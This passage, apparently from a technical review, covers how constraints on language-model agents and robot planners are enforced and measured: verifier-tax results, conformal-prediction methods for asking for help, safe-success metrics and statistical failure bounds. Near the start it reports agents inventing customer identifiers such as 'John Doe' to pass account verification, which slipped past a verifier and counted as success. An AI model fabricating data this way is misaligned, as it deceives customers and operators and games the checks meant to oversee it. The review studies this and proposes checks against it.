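| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Rates of safe success were as low or lower without the verifier, so it didn't cause the low rates. Token use was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high with it, counting both the added planning step and the checks.

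The main cause was invented identifiers. In one retail task, the customer didn't want to give personal details and asked for another way to verify the account. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted it, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. An audit of the logs found similar made-up data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes.

That is hard to reconcile with a verifier that stops 94% of unsafe actions. The 1,980 episodes with a verifier had 2,414 runs of rejections, a little more than one per episode. If these had been 94% of all the unsafe proposals, an unsafe proposal would have got through in fewer than one episode in ten. The 94% probably leaves out most of the invented identifiers, which the verifier didn't recognise as violations. The rule that accepts the last attempt applied in only 28 episodes, so it explains very little.

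Sah and colleagues put more weight on poor recovery, arguing that the agents couldn't find a permitted alternative after a block. Their figures give this only limited support, because the agents failed most tasks whether or not anything blocked them. Among episodes without a tool error, 18.7% succeeded when there was a rejection and 21.3% when there wasn't. The gap was wider among episodes with a tool error, where 7.7% succeeded with a rejection and 13.1% without one.

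Dantas and colleagues give the finding the lowest grade of certainty because it rests on a single unreplicated study. They attribute the finding to agents discovering other unsafe routes, but the detailed results suggest a simpler explanation, that the verifier missed the most common violation.

Soteria's results can't be compared fairly with the other study's because the models are too different, although both studies measure the share of tasks completed without a violation, on airline and retail tasks from two versions of the same benchmark. Without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini completed 34% of airline tasks without a violation, while GPT-OSS-20B completed none. The studies also count different violations. A formula that only requires a successful customer lookup before any change would accept "John Doe". Soteria shows that agents can complete tasks while constraints are enforced if the model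 is capable and the rules are exact, but it does not show how it would affect a model like GPT-OSS-20B.

Agent-C's tests come closer because they use the same version of the benchmark and include a small model, Qwen3-8B. Agent-C raised that model's rate of compliant completion on retail tasks from 11.3% to 42.1%. The simulated customers and the definition of a violation still differ, but the result shows that even small models need not lose much safe success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar gain from short Python checks on a call's arguments and the database. The blocked calls would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

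Sah and colleagues also propose a check for invented data, in which a program rejects any identifier in a call that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. In practice it would also have to accept identifiers the customer typed, such as an order number. The check doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, and it would have rejected "John Doe".

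## Bounding the failure rate by calibration and testing

Some instructions cannot be checked exactly. If a user tells the robot to take a clean mug out of the dishwasher and "put it somewhere sensible", no formula lists the sensible places, and households disagree about them. U-Define gives such requirements to a language-model judge, but Lee and colleagues note that these judges can be biased by the order or length of what they read. A user can compare the model's answers with a person's on a sample of tasks, and use the results to limit how often the system is wrong.

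### A threshold from twenty tasks

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The user collects *n* calibration tasks that resemble the real work, and a person marks the right action in each. The model gives every candidate action a score *f* between 0 and 1. For each calibration task, a program records how far the right action's score falls short of 1:

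$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(\text{right action in task } i).$$

Suppose the user accepts an error rate of ε. The program sorts the shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value $\hat q$. In a new task, the program keeps every action that scores at least $1-\hat q$. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose, and if none does, it stops.

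With 20 calibration tasks and ε = 10%, the position is ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19. If the three lowest scores that the model gave to a right action were 0.08, 0.22 and 0.35, the 19th smallest shortfall is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78, so the program keeps every action that scores 0.22 or more.

| Where to put it | Mug | Saucepan |
|---|---|---|
| cupboard | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| drying rack | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| worktop | 0.09 | 0.04 |
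| bin | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| What the robot does | asks: cupboard or rack? | uses the cupboard |

If the new task comes from the same source as the other 20, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. In 19 of those places, the shortfall is at most $\hat q$ and the set contains the right action, so the probability that the set contains it is 19/21, or 90.5%. The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new task. Without it, the program would use the 18th shortfall, and the probability would be only 18/21, or 85.7%.

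The robot asks more questions when the target is stricter. At 95%, the program uses the 20th shortfall, the threshold drops to 0.08, and the robot also offers the worktop for the mug. At 99%, the program would need the 21st shortfall, but there are only 20, so it has to keep every action and the robot has to ask every time. Avoiding this takes at least 99 calibration tasks.

### What the percentage covers

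The 90% is an average over tasks drawn from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, not the probability that the plan for this particular mug is right. The robot could be right every time about crockery and far less often about tools, and still average 90%.

The robot's success rate when it acts without asking can be lower than its success rate over all tasks. If it acts alone in 60% of tasks and all of its errors (10% of tasks) happen there, one in six of its unassisted actions is wrong.

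The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, but a user has only one. With 20 calibration tasks, there is about a 7% chance of drawing a set whose true coverage is below 80%. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), who brought conformal prediction to language-model planners in *Robots That Ask For Help*, collect 400 tasks and calibrate to a slightly stricter level than they need. With 99% probability, the target then holds for the set they drew.

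The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can execute the actions, and that the person answers truthfully. For an instruction like "somewhere sensible", the person who will use the robot should mark the calibration tasks. Someone else might keep mugs on hooks, and the robot would then be calibrated to that person's habits instead of the user's.

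The quality of the scores doesn't affect coverage. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E regardless of their content. Calibration made up for the bias, and the planner still reached its target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% when it used PaLM-2L.

### Plans with several steps

Errors accumulate over a plan. If each step is correct 95% of the time, ten independent steps are all correct only about 60% of the time. Requiring 99.5% at each step would keep the chance of any error in ten steps to at most 5%, the sum of ten 0.5% risks, but that takes at least 199 calibration tasks and leaves more actions in every set. A more basic problem is that the steps of one task aren't independent draws, because what the robot sees at step five depends on what it did at step four.

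Ren and colleagues solve both problems by calibrating on whole tasks. A task's score is the lowest score that the model gives to a right action anywhere in it:

$$f(\text{task}) = \min_t f(\text{right action at step } t).$$

If the right actions in the dishwasher task score 0.70, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.95, the task's score is the lowest of these, 0.45. The program computes the threshold from the task scores and applies it at every step. All the right actions in a plan pass the threshold exactly when the lowest-scoring one does, so a 95% target now covers the complete plan. When the robot asks, the person picks the right action, so the next step starts from a correct history, as in the calibration data.

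The method again leads to more questions, because a long task has more chances to contain a low score, which lowers the threshold for every step. The calibration tasks also need the same mix of lengths as the real ones.

### Reading token probabilities

Ren and colleagues built a system called KnowNo. At each step, the model first writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The program then calls the model again to ask which option is right, and reads the probability of each letter. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length. If several actions are acceptable, an extended version guarantees that the set contains at least one of them.

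In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the prompt described only in part. The target was for 75% of plans to be right. In 50 trials, 76% were right, compared with 41% without help, but the robot asked at least one question in 92% of the trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, 87% of plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. The difference comes from errors in the robot's movements, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

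These results are for a 2023 model, and a current one would surely ask for help less often. A very small model can ask far more often. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) calibrated Gemma3-1B for 95% coverage in a grid world with six possible actions. The model was so often confident and wrong that every set contained all six actions, so it asked for help at every step, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless in practice. Ordinary fine-tuning cut questions to 12.7% of steps, and fine-tuning that penalised large sets cut them to 9.7%. Even then, only half of the missions finished without a question. Users who can't train the model have to choose a better one instead.

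### Sampling answers instead

KnowNo needs token probabilities, which the strongest GPT-6 models don't return. With text-only access, a program can ask the same question several times and use each answer's frequency as its score. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes the guarantees from token-level calibration as stronger. This seems wrong for coverage, since the ranking argument works for any score computed the same way each time. But frequencies are coarser than token probabilities, and coarser scores tend to produce larger prediction sets. Ten samples, for example, can't distinguish an answer with a probability of 3% from one with 0.1%.

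Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, use sampling to translate instructions into temporal logic. Their program builds the formula one symbol at a time. For "pick up the red box and place it in storage", the result is

$$\Diamond(\text{p\_red\_box} \wedge \Diamond(\text{storage} \wedge \text{pd})),$$

where pd means that the robot puts the object down. For each symbol, the program asks GPT-4o ten times, discards answers that break the naming rules, and merges synonyms such as "red box" and "red package". With brackets and the end marker, this formula has 12 symbols and takes 120 calls.

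If more than one symbol remains in the set, the program queries a second model, DeepSeek v3, in the same way and keeps only the symbols in both sets. If more than one symbol still remains, it asks the user to choose. Calibration uses the lowest frequency of a correct symbol across all steps and both models, so the target applies to the whole formula.

| Method and test | Model calls | Target | Correct | Tasks with a question |
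|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, office kitchen | 2 per step | 85% | 87% | 67% |
| KnowNo, sorting food | 2 per step | 75% | 76% | 92% |
| ConformalNL2LTL, one model | 10 per symbol | 95% | 95.3% | 30% |
| ConformalNL2LTL, one model | 10 per symbol | 99% | 98.2% | 36.5% |
| ConformalNL2LTL, two models | 10 or 20 per symbol | 95% | 94.4% | 0% |
| ConformalNL2LTL, two models | 10 or 20 per symbol | 99% | 99.2% | 4% |

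The tasks and models differ too much for the table to show which kind of score is better. It does show that sampling can reach a high target with few questions, but only with many more calls to the model. For one model with a 95% target, cutting the number of samples from ten to five raised the share of formulas that needed a question from 30% to 58%. Always taking the most frequent answer, without calibration or help, gave 87.4% correct formulas.

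The results above are for delivery tasks, which also supplied the 200 calibration examples. Sundarsingh and colleagues then kept the same threshold but tested other kinds of task, such as relaying messages and answering people's questions. Only 84.5% of the formulas were right with a 99% target, and 79.5% with a 95% target. The program asked questions only slightly more often than before (for 6% of formulas at the 99% target), because the right symbol was frequently missing from the sets. A robot that asks few questions is therefore not necessarily getting the formulas right.

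### Withholding an answer

A person isn't always available to choose between options. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program that either accepts a complete formula or withholds it, based on two signals that need only text. The first comes from translating the formula back into English and having another model judge how well it matches the original instruction. The second comes from requesting five translations of the instruction and measuring how many are equivalent. Together this takes seven or eight model calls per formula.

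The average of the two signals gives a suspicion score. On *n* calibration examples with known answers, the program looks for the most permissive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{L+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where *L* is the number of wrong formulas it would accept and α is the risk budget. With 99 examples and a budget of 5%, it may accept at most four wrong ones. If no threshold achieves this, it withholds everything.

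The budget limits the share of *all* instructions that lead to an accepted, wrong formula. The share of accepted formulas that are wrong can be higher, and it matters more to anyone who executes them. For example, GPT-5.2, prompted with 20 examples, got about 48% of its translations into signal temporal logic wrong. With a budget of 10%, the program accepted 34.7% of these translations. If it used up the budget, 29% of the accepted formulas were wrong (10/34.7).

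Accepting formulas at random would have used up the same budget after about 21% were accepted, while a perfect score would have allowed 62% to be accepted. The two signals therefore help but are far from perfect: when all five translations agreed, 37.5% were still wrong. On ordinary linear temporal logic, where the model made even more errors, the program withheld every formula at this budget. On a logic for spatial tasks, with a fine-tuned model that was wrong only 15% of the time, it accepted 88.9%.

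Wang and colleagues add a pre-translation filter that rejects instructions unlike the calibration examples. When they calibrated on medium-difficulty formulas and tested on hard ones, the risk rose to 12.3%, and the filter reduced it to 7.6%. When they calibrated on hard formulas and tested on medium ones, the risk was 15.1% with or without the filter, because the test instructions resembled the calibration examples.

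The threshold rule does not depend on temporal logic, so a user could also apply it to the judge's score for "somewhere sensible" after marking a few hundred plans as acceptable or unacceptable.

### The number to report

Whatever methods a system combines, its user eventually has to test the whole system on new tasks. The main result should be the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks completed correctly and without a violation. Dantas and colleagues treat this rate as the primary measure of enforcement.

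*Conformance*, the share of tasks without a violation, is easier to get right and much easier to misuse. Take a system with these results on 200 tasks:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed without a violation | 150 |
| Model refused | 22 |
| Solver or model ran out of time | 16 |
| System fell back on an unverified plan, which missed the goal | 12 |

No plan broke a rule, so conformance is 100%. The safe success rate is 75%, or 150 of 200 tasks. Excluding the other 50 as technical problems would raise it to 100%, so refusals, timeouts and fallbacks belong in the denominator. Testers should also report fallbacks and tasks that needed a person's answer on separate lines. Fallbacks are plans that the system releases without its guarantee, as Meta-Ctrl does when its automaton leaves no route to the goal.

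A second system might complete 192 of the 200 tasks, break a rule in four of these and fail harmlessly in the other eight. Its conformance is 98% and its safe success rate is 94%. It is the better choice for drafting rotas but possibly the worse one for cancelling flights, so a report should give both numbers. The two can be far apart, as in the verifier-tax study, where blocking most unsafe actions left few tasks completed safely. For Soteria, He and colleagues report no violations and 1.7 times the average task success of the best baselines. The second figure shows that Soteria does not avoid violations merely by refusing tasks.

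### What zero failures prove

Soteria had no violations on 207 benchmark tasks. Suppose for a moment that these were independent draws from the work the system will do. If the true violation rate is *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is $(1-q)^n$. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record solves $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, so

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}, \qquad \text{and for } n = 207, \quad q \approx 1.4\%.$$

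With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is at most about 1.4%. The *rule of three*, which divides 3 by the number of tasks *n*, gives nearly the same bound. At 1,000 plans a day, a rate of 1.4% would mean 14 violations daily. A single failure in the 207 tasks would raise the bound to about 2.3%.

A tighter bound on the failure rate requires many more tests. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a program had models correct their descriptions of engineered systems until a checker found no errors. All 604 cases succeeded, but the failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%. Bounding it below 0.1% takes 2,995 tests without a failure, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the formula for a detector of AI-written text. The tester also has to choose the number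 of tests beforehand. The formula doesn't apply if the tester stops as soon as the results look good, or repairs a fault and reruns the same tasks.

Tests violate the independence condition more often than any other. He et al. ran four models on the same 207 tasks, so the 828 runs are not independent trials. The tasks also came from three benchmarks rather than a real customer's workload, so the 1.4% figure illustrates the arithmetic but does not bound Soteria's failure rate in service.

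*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) has a more extreme case. It tests a program that allows or denies an agent's actions and must record each decision, even if part of the system crashes. The checker found no violations in 125,112 decisions. If these were independent trials, the violation rate would be below 0.0024%. But violations could happen only in the few hundred milliseconds around a crash, and most types of crash occurred just five times. Five trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Likewise, 200 plans of 40 actions each count as 200 trials, even though the monitor checked 8,000 actions.

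### Breaking plans on purpose

A broken checker can also produce a clean record, so the crash test included a deliberately unsafe database setting that can lose recent records. The checker found missing decisions in all five runs with this setting, seven decisions in total, so it could evidently detect this kind of failure.

The equivalent test for a plan verifier is to damage valid plans and check whether it rejects them. Deleting one action from OPEN, GRAB, PUTIN, CLOSE gives four broken plans, and swapping two neighbouring actions gives three more. A verifier that doesn't check the goal would accept one of these seven, OPEN, GRAB, PUTIN. Some changes, such as adding OPEN, CLOSE at the start, leave the plan valid, and the verifier should still accept it. A person or a simulator has to decide which plans are broken, because relying on the verifier's own table would repeat any mistakes in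 it.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about software that runs agents in repeated cycles, reports a test of this kind with 209 defective cases and 62 harmless variations. Its checker accepted none of the defective cases and rejected none of the harmless ones. That bounds false acceptance at 1.8% and false rejection at 5.8%, using a two-sided interval, which gives slightly higher bounds than the formula above. An earlier version of the paper reported 1.4% for false acceptance because it divided by all 271 cases. An outside reviewer pointed out that harmless cases can't be falsely accepted, so they shouldn't be counted when calculating that rate.

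Even 1.8% may be too high for a model that seldom writes a valid plan, because the accepted plans can then include as many invalid ones as valid ones. Errors introduced mechanically are probably easier to detect than a strong model's mistakes, so the test set should include real failed plans from the model in use.

### How good the published evidence is

Most published results are probably too uncertain to substitute for this work. Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine principal claims in the field with GRADE, a scale from medical research that runs from High to Very Low. They rated seven Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

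The seven include the 24.8% to 34.2% accuracy of translations into PDDL, the verifier tax, and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains. Each rests on one or two studies. Most were also rated lower because the tasks were narrow or simulated, and because the researchers tested only one model family, released no code, or did not report how much results varied between runs.

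Two claims received a Moderate rating. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 cases. The other is that more than 90% of translations into temporal logic are syntactically correct, which is less useful than semantic correctness. Both ratings are somewhat generous, because Dantas and colleagues start every claim at High, while GRADE's own rules start observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues advise stricter readers to lower each rating by one level.

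The grades apply to measured figures, not to the proof that a loop with a sound verifier releases only valid plans, which needs no experiment. The main search ended in May 2026, so the grades predate some of the work described here. Dantas and colleagues say that the grades would rise with released code and specifications, fixed model versions, repeated runs with confidence intervals, larger sets of tasks that resemble real use, and several laboratories running the same tests independently.
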